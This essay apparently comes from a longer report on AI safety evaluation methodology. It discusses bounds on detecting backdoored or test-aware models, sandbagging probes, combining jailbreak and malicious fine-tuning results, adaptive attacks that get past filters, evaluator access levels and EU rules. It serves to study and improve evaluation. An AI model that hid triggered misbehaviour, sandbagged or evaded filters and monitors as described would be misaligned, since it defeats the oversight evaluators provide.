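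With ε = 0.0001, L = 1 and m = 1,000, the bound is 0.000025 × 0.9 = 0.0000225. It is tiny because the trigger is as rare in real use as in the tests, so the unsafe model's risk is only about 0.0001 higher than the safe one's. An error of this size would not matter to someone checking that a failure rate is below 1%. It could matter for a very popular model, since it amounts to 2,250 answers of the most harmful kind over 100 million requests, or if a single such answer might contribute to a catastrophe. At 10,000 queries the bound falls to zero and is uninformative.

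Errors can be much larger when the trigger is rare in tests but common in use. For an evaluator who draws test inputs at random, Srivastava proves a bound of

(δL/4) × (1 − ε)^m.

If 10% of real inputs contain the trigger and the other numbers stay the same, the bound is about 0.0226, roughly 1,000 times the adaptive bound. Test awareness could produce this gap, because the signs of real use may be rare in tests but present in almost every real conversation.

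A third result extends the problem to adaptive evaluators. It uses a function that is easy to compute but practically impossible to reverse without a secret key. The model misbehaves only when the input contains a matching pair of numbers, which the key holder can put into every real input. An evaluator could not find such a pair with any feasible number of queries. The result relies on standard but unproven cryptographic assumptions, and on the evaluator being unable to compute the function. The model has to contain the function to check the pairs, so someone who had the weights and found the function could make matching pairs themselves.

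All three results concern the worst model that could exist. They don't show that ordinary training produces such models, and Srivastava says so.

The paper also calculates how many samples an evaluator needs with a probe that detects when the trigger is active. The probe's quality is

γ = sensitivity + specificity − 1,

where sensitivity is the share of active cases the probe catches and specificity is the share of inactive cases it correctly leaves alone. A probe that is right 90% of the time in both cases has γ = 0.8. To estimate the risk to within r, with a probability of at most η of missing by more, the paper asks for

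18/(γ²r²) × ln(12/η)

samples. With γ = 0.8, r = 0.05 and η = 0.05, this is 11,250 × 5.48, or about 61,700 samples from real use and as many again from tests.

This does not show that weights solve the problem. Before a release, an evaluator has few or no samples from real use. An evaluator who had 738 of them and could score the harm in each answer wouldn't need the probe, because averaging the scores would give the same precision. This follows from a standard inequality that the paper also uses.

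The formula that corrects for the probe's mistakes is also wrong, because its proof drops a factor. Suppose the trigger is active in 10% of inputs and always causes harm of 1, while other inputs cause none, so the true risk is 0.1. With γ = 0.8 and unlimited samples from real use, the paper's method gives an estimate of about 0.012, which is outside the guaranteed error margin of 0.05.

A corrected formula would still need a probe of known quality. Measuring sensitivity requires examples in which the trigger is definitely active, and an evaluator who doesn't know the trigger has none. The team in the Institute's game tried to get around this by telling models to sandbag and checking that the probe's score rose. The score didn't rise on Oak, so the team rightly ignored that probe, but was then left without a working one. A lower-quality probe also requires many more samples. If γ is 0.1 instead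 of 0.8, the paper's formula gives a sample size 64 times as large, or about 3.9 million.

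## Turning the results into an estimate for a closed or an open model

After all these tests, an evaluator may have separate success rates for queries, gradient strings, strings made on surrogate models, and several altered copies of the model. Averaging them or reporting the highest would usually mislead, because they describe what different attackers could do. A sound estimate takes six steps:

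1. Fix the attacker, including their access, skill and budget.
2. Keep only the results that this attacker could reproduce.
3. Take the union of the successes, so that a request counts as broken if any remaining attack broke it.
4. Add capability by grading how useful the answers are.
5. Add the safeguards around the deployed model, such as filters.
6. State which attacks nobody tried.

### A worked example

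The numbers in this example are invented. An evaluator with white-box access to a closed model tries 100 harmful requests. Query-only attacks succeed on 14 of them, and adversarial strings optimized with gradients succeed on 9. At least one of the two methods succeeds on 18. The evaluator also fine-tunes a copy of the model to stop refusing, and that copy answers 97.

Someone who uses the model through a chat service can't fine-tune it but can send any prompt, including a gradient string that somebody else found. The estimate for this user therefore includes the 14 and the 9 from gradient strings, but not the 97 from fine-tuning. Together the first two attacks succeed on 18 requests, with 5 in common (14 + 9 − 18), so adding their results would count 5 requests twice, and reporting only the better attack would leave out 4. The estimate should be given as at least 18, since the evaluator did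 not try every possible prompt. An evaluator who assumes that no user will get the gradient strings could report 14, plus whatever strings from surrogate models add, but should state that assumption.

Someone who holds the weights could get the model to comply with 97 of the requests. The true number may be higher, because a clever prompt might work on the three that the tuned copy still refused.

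A customer who can fine-tune the model through the developer's service falls between these two attackers. To estimate the risk from that customer, the evaluator would have to fine-tune through the same service with the developer's screening switched on. *Jailbreak-Tuning* (2025) takes this approach, attacking GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.0 Flash and other closed models through their developers' fine-tuning services.

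So far the example only counts answers. To add capability, let hᵢ(a) be a grade from 0 to 1 for the answer that attack a gets to request i. Then

estimate = average over all requests i of the highest hᵢ(a) among the attacks kept.

If every harmful answer gets a 1, the estimate is 18% for the chat user and 97% for a holder of the weights. If experts instead give a 1 only to answers that would help an attacker, and 12 of the 18 and 70 of the 97 qualify, the estimates fall to 12% and 70%. The report should also include the single most dangerous answer, because one complete set of instructions could matter more than 17 vague ones. For a holder of the weights, the evaluator should also train the model on the dangerous subject, since the 97 reflects only the loss of refusals.

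Automated grading can make these figures too low as well as too high. Timm and colleagues compared their AI judges with human labels on 600 jailbreak attempts. The judges wrongly flagged 2.3% of the harmless answers but missed 23.6% of the harmful ones. If a judge missed 23.6% of successful jailbreaks and made no other errors, 18 detected successes would mean about 24 real ones. Timm and colleagues did not check whether the answers were accurate. They cite newer research that found jailbreaks stop reducing answer quality as models become more capable, so an evaluator shouldn't rely on lower quality to limit harm.

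### What a filter takes away

Suppose the service in the example also has a filter that stops 90% of attacks. If its errors are independent of the attack, then

18 × (1 − 0.9) = 1.8,

or about two requests in 100. This calculation is tempting because it lets a developer test the model and the filter separately and multiply the results. But attackers adapt. If one has ten different working prompts for each of the 18 requests, and the filter catches each prompt with an independent 90% chance, at least one prompt gets through 65% of the time. That leaves about 12 requests instead of two.

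The errors may not be independent either, because a disguise that gets a request past the model may also get it past the filter. Timm and colleagues note that people can often bypass text filters by obscuring or rephrasing a request. If 6 of the 18 successful attacks use a code that the filter can't read, at least those 6 will get through, however well the filter does on average. The dependence can also help the defender, since a filter trained to spot gibberish might stop every gradient string.

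Without a direct test, the figure for a chat user facing this filter could be anywhere from 0 to 18 on the known attacks, and higher if the evaluator missed some. The evaluator should attack the whole service with the filter running and adapt the attacks to what the filter blocks. Nasr and colleagues used such adaptive attacks to break defences whose developers had reported almost no successful attacks.

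| Attacker | Results that count | Before filters | With the 90% filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat user | Query-only attacks and gradient strings | At least 18 | 1.8 if errors are independent, otherwise unknown until tested |
| Fine-tuning customer | The same, plus copies tuned through the service | At least 18, needs its own test | Depends on whether the filter covers tuned copies |
| Thief or holder of open weights | All of them | At least 97 | At least 97, since they can run the model without the filter |

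The last step is to state what the evaluation left out. Timm and colleagues do this well. They warn that the adaptive attacks they omitted can be particularly effective on the most robust models, where fixed attacks tend to stop making progress.

### Testing a closed model harder than its users can

Che and colleagues argue that developers should do tampering tests even on a model whose weights they will never publish, although the table suggests they could skip them. They compare this to designing buildings for more than the expected load. Brief fine-tuning tends to bring out suppressed abilities at least as well as the best known prompts, so a model that stays safe after fine-tuning will probably stay safe against prompts nobody has thought of.

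By this argument, a low result is much more informative than a high one. If every prompt in the example had failed and the tuned copy had answered only 3 requests, the evaluator would have good reason to think that undiscovered prompts add little. With the actual result of 97, the chat user's figure could be anywhere between 18 and 100.

The comparison with buildings is imperfect because fine-tuning and prompting are different kinds of attack. A beam that holds three tonnes will hold one tonne, since both are loads of the same kind, but resistance to fine-tuning doesn't logically guarantee resistance to prompts. The evidence connecting the two comes from experiments, and in those by Che and colleagues, a good prompt still did better than fine-tuning on a few models. A tampering test therefore gives a cautious estimate of what a chat user could elicit, one that will usually, but not always,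 be too high. For someone who holds the weights, the result is still a lower bound, because a better way of tampering may exist. Tse and colleagues therefore overstate the case when they write that tampering tests give tighter upper bounds on worst-case behaviour.

Critics can fairly object that 97 may be far too high an estimate for the chat service. A regulator who relied on it might block a useful product over attacks that none of its users can carry out. This is a good reason not to publish 97 alone, but it isn't a reason to skip the test. The developer can report both 18 and 97 and say which attackers each figure describes.

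The higher figure also matters if the weights may leave the developer's control. Suppose the developer in the example puts the chance of theft at 2% over the model's lifetime. Multiplying 97 by 2% gives about 1.9, close to the 1.8 left for chat users in the most optimistic filter calculation. This comparison is crude because thieves and chat users differ in number and skill, the 2% would be very hard to estimate, and a thief could post the weights for everyone. But it shows that once filters work well, even a small chance of theft can account for much of the remaining risk.

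Developers also release weights on purpose. According to Tse and colleagues, some of whom work at the Chinese developer Z.AI, the company first let vetted security partners test GLM-5.3, then offered wider access through its service, and published the weights only after finishing its safety evaluations. A developer with a plan like this needs the risk estimate for someone who holds the weights before it publishes them, because afterward the estimate can't change the decision.

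### When every model scores near 100%

Tampering works so well that its success rates differ little between models. In tests by Hossain and colleagues, the worst harm scores of all the models with 7 or 8 billion weights and no added defences fell between 0.86 and 0.90 on a scale from 0 to 1. A developer could spend a year on safety training without changing a model's worst score.

One remedy is to measure the effort an attack needs, which already works for prompt-based attacks. AISI has found universal jailbreaks in every system it tested, so a yes-or-no test would rate them all the same. But finding one for biological misuse took its experts 40 times as long on the later of two models released six months apart. According to the talk *State of Jailbreaks*, the time also differs between providers, with some of the latest models taking about 30 minutes to jailbreak and others about five hours.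 Timm and colleagues' estimates of the cost of finding a universal jailbreak varied more than a hundredfold between leading closed models.

Casper and colleagues list tokens, training steps, computation and human effort as possible measures of tampering, and these can rank the same models differently. Hossain and colleagues use a simpler substitute, the average of a model's harm scores over all the malicious kinds of tampering, on the theory that an attacker needs to search less when most methods work. Qwen3-4B and its base version, which lacks the later training, have similar worst scores (0.85 and 0.89), but their averages are further apart (0.76 and 0.84). Part of the difference in averages comes from lower-quality answers, so it doesn't reflect effort alone.

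Effort is also an imperfect measure. Someone may know an easier attack, so the measured effort is only an upper limit on the minimum needed. Effort also depends on what the attacker starts with, and the dollar figures from Timm and colleagues assume an attacker who already has the team's software. Even large differences in effort may matter little in practice. Casper and colleagues point out that thousands of fine-tuning steps may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars. In that case, a model that resists for 5,000 steps is better than one that resists for 16, but neither would delay a determined thief for long.

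A harder objection is that the evidence linking resistance to tampering with resistance to prompts comes from versions of one small Llama model, while the strongest closed models are far larger and were trained differently. Fine-tuning clearly works on larger models. With jailbreak-tuning, which trains a model on harmful examples that contain a jailbreak, Hossain and colleagues brought Qwen3-32B to 0.88, compared with 0.89 for the 8-billion-weight version. But this result doesn't show that resistance to tampering predicts resistance to prompts in larger models.

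Nobody has a good answer to this yet, but developers could get one by fine-tuning several of their older closed models and comparing the results with their records of the jailbreaks people found after each release. If the models that resisted fine-tuning also had fewer jailbreaks, that would show the link holds for models of the size that matters. Until then, the case for tampering tests on closed models rests mainly on the possibility that the weights will be stolen or released later, and on the value of a low result. These reasons justify running a test that can take as few as 16 training steps, but they don't justify using its result in place of attacks on the service itself.

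### Open models

A developer can publish a filter with an open model's weights, but anyone running the model can leave it out. AISI's *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems* argues that releasing such tools still has some value, because they can prevent accidents, hinder unsophisticated users and give other companies something to build on. They don't reduce the worst-case risk, so the estimate for an open model omits the fifth step of the procedure. In the example, publishing the weights would raise the figure from between 0 and 18 on the known attacks to at least 97. A company that hosts an open model can add its own filter, but this protects only against misuse by that company's customers.

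The developer of an open model can't control what information people give the model. Casper and colleagues describe an experiment in which a model that lacked knowledge of biological threats could still answer questions about them when the prompt included a textbook or paper containing the answer. Tests of an open model should therefore give it documents and search tools, even if the developer removed the dangerous material from the training data.

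Fixing the attacker is also harder. Tse and colleagues distinguish four levels:

- ordinary users, who rely on published jailbreaks and ready-made tools
- skilled developers, who can do cheap fine-tuning on a single server
- professional teams, who can retrain the whole model and build software around it
- well-resourced actors, with money, data and expertise comparable to the developer's own

An open release reaches all four at once, and ordinary users aren't limited to what they could get from the model themselves. In the example, their figure would rise from 18 to 97 as soon as a professional team posted a copy without refusals. Tse and colleagues therefore judge an open model by what a well-resourced actor could get out of it.

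Mistakes in the estimate also last longer for an open model. In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a closed model, and went back to the earlier version after outside testers found that the new one flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. It could not do the same with gpt-oss-120b, which people were downloading more than 3 million times a month when Casper and colleagues wrote. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) says that open-weight models come with "no undo button". A developer can stop offering the download, which AISI says may slow the spread, or publish a safer version, but people can keep the old one.

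The estimate for an open model therefore has to hold for as long as people use the model. A closed model's developer can patch weaknesses and test again, while attacks on a published copy can only accumulate. Jailbreak-tuning, a recent method, did the most damage on 14 of the 21 models that Hossain and colleagues tested, though its average lead over ordinary harmful fine-tuning was small. New ways of removing refusals can't add much when the old ones already remove most of them. Dangerous ability has more room to rise, because better training data, longer training and better software tools can improve a published model years after its release.

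Estimates that rely on a model's resistance to tampering need particular care. *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (2026) defines a guarantee of tamper resistance relative to a named family of attacks, which specifies what the attacker trains, the algorithm and the step sizes. A guarantee tested against one attack covers only that attack, and a guarantee for a whole family must hold for every attack in it. The paper's guarantees count training steps, so if an attacker first reworks the model to make it easier to train, the estimate must include that work separately. Casper and colleagues add that researchers have not yet seriously tested tamper-resistant models against several other kinds of change, such as merging two models or storing the weights less precisely.

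Evaluators can't test methods that don't exist yet, but they can allow for them in their estimates. They can plot the model's dangerous capability against the amount of fine-tuning. If the score is still rising when the budget runs out, a richer attacker could probably reach a much higher one. They can also apply the newest methods to an older open model to see how far off its original estimate was. Tse and colleagues suggest treating an open model as dangerous at a lower measured capability than a closed one, and reporting wider uncertainty. They don't say how much lower, but applying new methods to older models would give developers some basis for choosing a threshold.

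Most published estimates don't include this step. Casper and colleagues knew of only one leading open-weight model, gpt-oss, whose developer had reported malicious fine-tuning tests before release.

### A checklist for published estimates

- Which attacker does the figure describe, and could that attacker reproduce every result behind it?
- Did the evaluator test the version that people will use, with the same filters, and adapt the attacks to those filters?
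- Does the figure combine successes request by request, or give only the best single attack?
- How many tries, how much computation and how much expert time did each attack get?
- Did someone competent read the answers, and how often did the judge make mistakes in each direction?
- If the model is closed, is there a separate figure for theft, later release and customers who can fine-tune it?
- If the model is open, did the evaluator train it on the dangerous subject and give it documents and tools, and had its score stopped rising?
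- Which kinds of attack did nobody try?

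## Choosing how much access an evaluator needs

An evaluator who can only send queries can't run some checks, such as training the model on a dangerous subject or finding out what a thief could do with it. Most of these checks require some way to work with the weights but not a copy of them, and a developer can offer many kinds of access between queries and a full copy.

### The argument for more than queries

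Casper and colleagues set out the main argument in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024). For a worst-case estimate, it comes down to six premises:

- Nobody can try more than a sliver of the possible inputs, so a black-box result depends on which ones the evaluator thought of.
- Gradients find stronger attacks on the input, and find them more cheaply.
- Changing activations or fine-tuning the model brings out failures that a search over inputs would miss.
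- Studying a model's internals can give evidence that an ability or tendency is absent, which queries can't.
- Code, training data and the developer's own test results help evaluators design better tests.
- Developers can provide all this without the weights leaving their servers, and with no more risk of leaks than their own employees pose.

They conclude that a more demanding audit needs deeper access, and that every audit should state what access it had.

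The premise about inputs has held up well. In He et al., success rates on Gemini 3.1 Pro ranged from 2% to 80% with the same access, which also shows how much an evaluator can gain from better queries before asking for anything else.

The premise about gradients has held up least well. Much of the original evidence came from image recognition, and Casper and colleagues acknowledged in 2024 that gradients are harder to use on text and that some black-box attacks on language models are competitive. In the one direct comparison by Nasr and colleagues, reinforcement learning slightly beat the gradient-based GCG. The much better algorithms in *Claudini* suggest that gradients may recover some of their advantage. For now, it is safer to claim, as the 2024 paper also does, that gradients find different failures, such as gibberish strings that no person would think of. An evaluator who has already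 run a strong query-only search should expect gradients to add some successes but not to change the estimate dramatically.

The evidence is strongest for giving evaluators enough access to tamper with the model. In 2024, the evidence that models that resist activation attacks also resist input attacks came from image models. Che and colleagues have since tested language models with suppressed knowledge, and the best tampering attack recovered about seven times as many points of accuracy as the best input attack.

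The evidence on reading a model's internals is mixed, and so far internals have been more useful for giving evaluators leads than for giving them assurance. Casper and colleagues give the example of an auditor who wants to know whether a model panders to users' politics. An auditor limited to queries can only look for pandering in the model's answers, but one with access to activations can train a classifier to tell conservative users from liberal ones. If no classifier can, the model has no basis for treating them differently. This is a good argument if the classifier fails because the activations don't contain the information, but it may also fail because it is a poor classifier or reads the wrong layer. If it succeeds, the auditor learns little, since a model can register someone's politics without pandering to them. In the UK AI Security Institute's sandbagging game, the probes also reacted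 to an unrelated habit, and the team didn't trust them.

In *Black box auditing is fine* (2024), a blunt reply to the 2024 paper, the working auditor mathbabe argues that an audit should establish whether a system harms people, not why. Auditors can use the full record of how the system has treated real people, so they don't need to guess at strange inputs. That works for software that has been ranking patients or job applicants for years, but an unreleased model has no such record, and a worst-case estimate concerns events that may never have happened. mathbabe also says that a system's reasoning doesn't matter if it consistently passes the tests, which is a risky assumption about a model that may detect them. But mathbabe is right that explaining and repairing failures are separate jobs from finding them. Several of the 2024 paper's points concern those jobs and have little bearing on a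 worst-case estimate.

*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) treats black-box access as the minimum for an informative audit but leaves open when an auditor needs more. That depends on what the auditor has to find out.

### What each kind of access adds

Turning off the filters around a model lets an evaluator test the model's own safeguards separately from the filters. If 18 attacks work with the filters off and 3 with them on, the filters stopped 15. An evaluator who can also see the filters' scores can tell how close each prompt came to getting through. According to Charnock and colleagues, OpenAI and Anthropic have given UK AISI and CAISI several versions of their filters, along with scores, design details and known weaknesses.

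Token probabilities show how likely a rare reply is. They also make other estimates more precise for the same number of samples, which helps an evaluator who is short of time.

Full reasoning traces help to explain a low score because they can show whether the model refused, made a mistake on purpose or didn't know the answer. They don't show when a model recognizes a test without saying so, but an evaluator who is allowed to edit them can run experiments like the one Apollo Research ran on o3.

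Evaluators can use a fine-tuning service with the developer's screening on to test what a paying customer could do to the model. With the screening off, they can test whether training brings out hidden abilities, as well as much of what someone who stole the model could do. Charnock and colleagues class unscreened fine-tuning as grey-box access, while Casper and colleagues list fine-tuning among the techniques that grey-box access doesn't allow. Readers therefore can't tell from the term "grey-box" alone whether an evaluator could fine-tune the model, so it would be clearer for reports to list the available techniques.

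An evaluator can read or change activations, or compute gradients, by sending instructions to a server that holds the weights. *NNsight and NDIF* (2024) describes a working system in which the researcher writes an experiment as a graph of operations, such as "record the activations at layer 20 and subtract this direction", and the server runs it inside the model. The system serves open-weight models, but a developer could build something similar for a closed one.

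Evaluators who work on the developer's premises can also examine training data, versions of the model saved during training and monitoring records, and can talk with staff. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that some of the worst failures could happen while a company uses a model internally, long before its release, so testing the final version can't catch them.

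A copy of the weights adds little to what an evaluator can learn about the model, since remote or on-site access allows the same computations. Its main advantage is independence, because the evaluator can keep the test questions secret, repeat the tests for years, and be sure that nobody has swapped the model between tests. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) reports that no outside evaluator is known to have received an unprotected copy of a leading closed model so that it could keep a test secret.

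### How far a helpful-only model goes

Nobody seems to have directly measured how much of the gain from weight access an evaluator could get by querying a helpful-only model instead. OpenAI's test of gpt-oss allows a rough estimate for one model. On the weapons questions, removing refusals accounted for 87% of the total gain, or 94% with browsing. On the other three biology tests, where the model seldom refused, a helpful-only version would have added almost nothing, and the biology training added less than 3 points.

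Dombrowski and colleagues' results also support this, since removing the safeguards barely changed the models' accuracy. If refusals are all that prevents an evaluator from measuring a model's ability, a helpful-only model probably provides most of what the weights would.

Testing a helpful-only copy can miss nearly all of an ability when something other than refusals hides it. A helpful-only copy of the rerouted Llama that Che and colleagues tested would probably still score about 28% on hazardous biology, compared with 66% after tampering, unless the developer had made it from a version saved before the suppression. Removing refusals also didn't expose sandbagging in the Institute's game.

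Testing a helpful-only model also can't measure how much capability an attacker could add by training the model on a dangerous subject, or how hard the released version is to jailbreak. And the evaluator has to trust that the developer didn't accidentally make the helpful-only model less capable. Comparing the two versions on harmless questions is an easy check, though it wouldn't detect a loss of capability limited to dangerous subjects.

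A developer should first offer evaluators a helpful-only model. It should also offer unscreened fine-tuning if it has tried to suppress the model's knowledge, if anyone suspects sandbagging, or if the weights may become public.

### Three levels of access

Charnock and colleagues propose three access levels, AL1 to AL3, that combine access to the model with information about it and time to test it. Each level includes everything in the one before.

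| | AL1 | AL2 adds | AL3 adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Queries before release, a helpful-only version, versions saved during training, reasoning traces, filters on or off | Token probabilities, unscreened fine-tuning, control over sampling, the filters' responses | Activations and gradients, fine-tuning towards any objective, direct access to the filters |
| Information | Topics included in and left out of the training data, system prompt, tools, safeguards and how well they work, brief statements about internal tests | Tool and sampling settings, a detailed account of how the developer ran its tests | A breakdown of the training data, full internal test reports and transcripts, the design of the software around the model |
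| Time | At least 20 business days | At least 20 business days | More than 20 business days |
| Might suit | Minor updates and low-risk models | Large jumps in capability | Step changes in capability, or releases that depend on the results |

The levels follow terms in the European Union's code of practice for AI developers. Charnock and colleagues think AL2 is "clearly within reach" for leading companies. They say AL3 goes beyond current practice because, as of January 2026, no outside evaluator had piloted white-box access to a closed model.

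Time can limit an evaluation as much as model access does. Outside evaluators of Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 had one week, a quarter of the proposed minimum. Charnock and colleagues say that evaluators with three weeks or less can run existing tests and find obvious weaknesses, but usually can't build new tests or repeat failed ones. In the sandbagging game, the team had enough access to fine-tune Oak on hacking challenges but lacked the time.

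Information from the developer can save some of that time. Casper and colleagues note that developers may spend weeks or months finding good settings for fine-tuning. An evaluator who has to guess the settings may train the model badly and report that it lacks an ability that a more patient thief would find. Full test reports can also show that a developer measured a model only with its safeguards on. For one evaluation, OpenAI gave METR a statement that METR's findings didn't contradict OpenAI's own, which is useful, but much less so than the results themselves.

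The bundles don't fit every case. A minor update would get AL1, but an evaluator who suspects sandbagging still needs the fine-tuning in AL2. Charnock and colleagues allow for this by letting companies mix levels. They also warn that one kind of access can't always replace another, since a hidden trigger may be very hard to find with queries even if the evaluator has all the training data.

### What deeper access costs

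The risk of theft is the most serious drawback of sharing weights with an evaluator, and a strong reason to keep the weights on the developer's servers. But an evaluator may still be able to work out parts of a model from what the server returns.

The last step of a language model shows how. It multiplies a list of d activations by a table of weights, W, to give each token in the vocabulary a score:

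scores = W × activations.

Because each list of scores is computed from only d numbers, the lists can vary in at most d independent ways, however many prompts the evaluator sends. Someone who collects more than d complete lists can count those ways and learn d, which many developers keep secret. Charnock and colleagues cite research in which Nicholas Carlini and others recovered such details from token probabilities.

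Activations can reveal more. If an interface shows the numbers entering and leaving a step that only multiplies by weights, an evaluator can solve for every weight in that step using d sufficiently different inputs, or 4,096 inputs when d = 4,096. A developer can reduce this risk by returning only final results, such as a probe's score, and by limiting the volume of data. But strict limits would also block some legitimate tests, so Casper and colleagues suggest letting a developer object to a particular request and have someone settle the dispute.

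An evaluator's findings can also leak, and a working jailbreak, a set of fine-tuning examples or a list of a filter's weaknesses would help an attacker. A dishonest evaluator could also use a helpful-only model for a cyberattack. The danger therefore doesn't always increase with the depth of access. Charnock and colleagues put helpful-only models in their lowest access level, although a criminal could use one immediately. Access to token probabilities, by contrast, mainly puts trade secrets at risk.

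Evaluators who work for several developers might carry know-how from one to another. Casper and colleagues reply that developers already recruit each other's researchers, which may be a bigger risk. They point to confidentiality rules in financial auditing and to the International Atomic Energy Agency, whose more than 300 inspectors visit nuclear sites. These are reasonable models for handling secrets, but stolen weights could do more harm than most secrets in a company's accounts.

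Deeper access also takes up the time of the developer's staff, who set up secure systems, supervise the work and answer questions. A longer evaluation may delay a release, or the developer may change the model in the meantime, so that the results describe a version nobody will use. Charnock and colleagues suggest appointing one person to handle each evaluation and using standard terms to shorten negotiations.

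### Access without handing over the weights

On-site work is currently the most practical way to give outsiders deep access. GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, published in September 2026, argues that on-site work allows deeper access under stronger security controls. In October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* announced that a team from METR had started receiving employee-like access.

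OpenAI followed in November with four groups: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce (OpenAI, *Our first phase of embedded assessments*). The terms quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026) include access to saved versions of models, source code and training data, depending on what each evaluation needs. Goodfire will analyse the models' internals, which goes beyond anything Charnock and colleagues had found in January, though the work is mainly for OpenAI's own researchers. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six working at OpenAI for four months. These first projects focus on whether models act against their developer's intentions and whether monitoring would catch them, so they won't show how much a model could help someone build a weapon.

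Secure enclaves might one day remove the need to travel. An enclave is a protected part of a processor that encrypts everything it keeps in memory, with a key that never leaves the chip. Even the company that owns the computer can't read the contents. The chip also signs a fingerprint of the software in the enclave, so that outsiders can check what will run before they send anything. Trask and colleagues use this to hide the developer's weights and the evaluator's questions from each other:

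1. One side starts an enclave, and both check its fingerprint.
2. The developer sends the weights and the evaluator sends the questions, both encrypted.
3. Each side reviews the other's code and approves it.
4. The enclave runs the test and releases the results to whoever the two sides have agreed on.

Either side can black out secret parts of its code if those parts use only approved functions that can't send data out. Everyone still has to trust the chip's manufacturer and trust that it isn't colluding with the company that runs the computer.

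In 2024, OpenMined, a nonprofit, tried an early version with UK AISI and Anthropic, using GPT-2, a small, old model, and five test questions. The 2026 pilot used a commercial model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, and unpublished questions about weapons, cyberattacks and other harms. This was progress, but Google made the model, owned the cloud and ran the service that verified the enclave, so evaluators had to partly trust the company the enclave was meant to keep out. They also couldn't inspect all of Google's code, because rewriting it with only public functions would have taken too much work.

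Speed is no longer much of an obstacle to running models in secure enclaves. Trask and colleagues cite an Nvidia figure of less than 5% extra computation. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) reports under 7% for a Llama model with 8 billion weights and almost nothing for one with 70 billion. The earlier *Attestable Audits* (2025) had to compress an 8-billion-weight Llama, and the enclave still doubled the cost because it needed a larger machine.

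Model size is a harder problem. The 2026 pilot ran on one chip with 80 gigabytes of memory. A model with a trillion weights, stored at one byte each, would need at least 13 of these chips just to store its weights, and Trask and colleagues have not yet extended their method to large clusters. They say that legal agreements and code review are the main bottleneck for now.

Enclaves also leave some risks. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* notes that fast enclaves give up resistance to physical attacks, and *Attestable Audits* notes that someone may still extract details of a model through prompts. The 2026 pilot only ran questions and collected answers, so it protected a black-box test. Fine-tuning inside an enclave should be possible, but *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) describes running a finished model as easier. As of late 2026, enclaves are a promising way to keep test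 questions secret, but on-site work or a developer's own interface is better for fine-tuning and for studying the internals of the largest models.

### Matching questions to access

An evaluator who can only send queries can't be certain which model is answering. Brundage and colleagues propose four levels of assurance for audits, and only at the highest could an auditor rule out serious deception by the company. They say the top two levels aren't feasible yet. The table below assumes the developer is honest in every row except the last, which is also the only row where a copy of the weights is hard to replace with other kinds of access.

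| Question | Least access that can answer it |
|---|---|
| What can an ordinary user get from the service? | Queries with the filters on, and enough of them to adapt the attacks |
| How much do the filters contribute? | Queries with the filters on and off |
| What can the model do when it doesn't refuse? | Queries to a helpful-only version, with tools |
| How likely is a very rare harmful reply? | Token probabilities |
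| Does a low score come from a refusal or a lack of ability? | Reasoning traces or a helpful-only version |
| What could a fine-tuning customer do? | The fine-tuning service, with its screening on |
| Is the model hiding an ability? | Unscreened fine-tuning on correct demonstrations |
| What could a thief or a holder of open weights do? | Unscreened fine-tuning with a large budget, plus remote changes to activations |
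| What do gradients add to a query-only search? | Remote computation of gradients |
| Does unspoken test awareness change the model's behaviour? | Remote reading and changing of activations |
| Did problems appear during training or internal use? | On-site access to saved versions, training data and monitoring records |
| Is this the model the developer will release, and are the test questions still secret? | A copy of the weights, or an enclave that the developer doesn't control |

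## What laws and agreements give evaluators

Outside evaluators of a closed model mostly get whatever access the developer chooses. Few laws require more, and most of the recent changes come from voluntary agreements, including several that place evaluators inside the companies.

### The EU's power to demand access

The European Commission has the strongest legal power. Article 92 of the EU's AI Act lets the Commission's AI Office, which oversees general-purpose models such as those behind chatbots, evaluate a model. The Commission can also appoint independent experts to do this. The office can use this power when a developer's documents don't settle whether the developer is complying with the act, or to investigate a serious risk at EU level, for instance after a warning from the act's scientific panel. A developer that refuses access can be fined up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover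 or €15 million, whichever is higher.

The Commission may request access through "APIs or further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code". An API lets one program send requests to another, so the narrowest reading of this wording is black-box access plus some code. The article does not name weights, gradients or fine-tuning, though "further appropriate technical means" is broad enough to cover all three. A developer that wanted to give less could argue that an API was enough.

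The difference could be large. In the earlier invented example, the AI Office might find most of the 14 successes that need only queries through an API, but it would need unscreened fine-tuning to find the 97 requests that a thief could get answered.

The Commission gained this power on August 2, 2026. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that an amendment that took effect a week earlier postponed the act's duties for high-risk AI systems. Those duties are separate from the rules for general-purpose models. Article 92 doesn't require an evaluation before each release, so a model could be in public use for months before one begins. If the model is open-weight, the AI Office can then download the weights like anyone else, but its findings come too late to affect the decision to publish them.

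### The EU's code of practice

The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (2025) is much more specific. Developers can choose to follow it to show that they comply with the act. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, but Meta declined. Developers that don't sign must still evaluate their most powerful models and show in some other way that their tests are good enough.

Under the code's safety chapter, evaluation teams must have adequate access to the model, including, as appropriate, its activations, gradients and token probabilities. They should also get the version with the fewest safeguards, such as a helpful-only model. The code lists fine-tuning as one way to draw out a model's abilities. It suggests allowing at least 20 business days for most evaluations.

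It also requires evaluators to match what realistic attackers could do to draw out those abilities. If the risk scenario includes theft of the weights, this requirement is a good argument for testing with malicious fine-tuning. A developer could reply that its security makes theft unrealistic, and the AI Office would then have to judge that claim.

Signatories must bring in independent outside evaluators for each serious risk unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe, or they search and can't find anyone qualified. After release, they must also give some outside evaluators free access to the model's most capable version on the market, its reasoning traces and its least restricted version.

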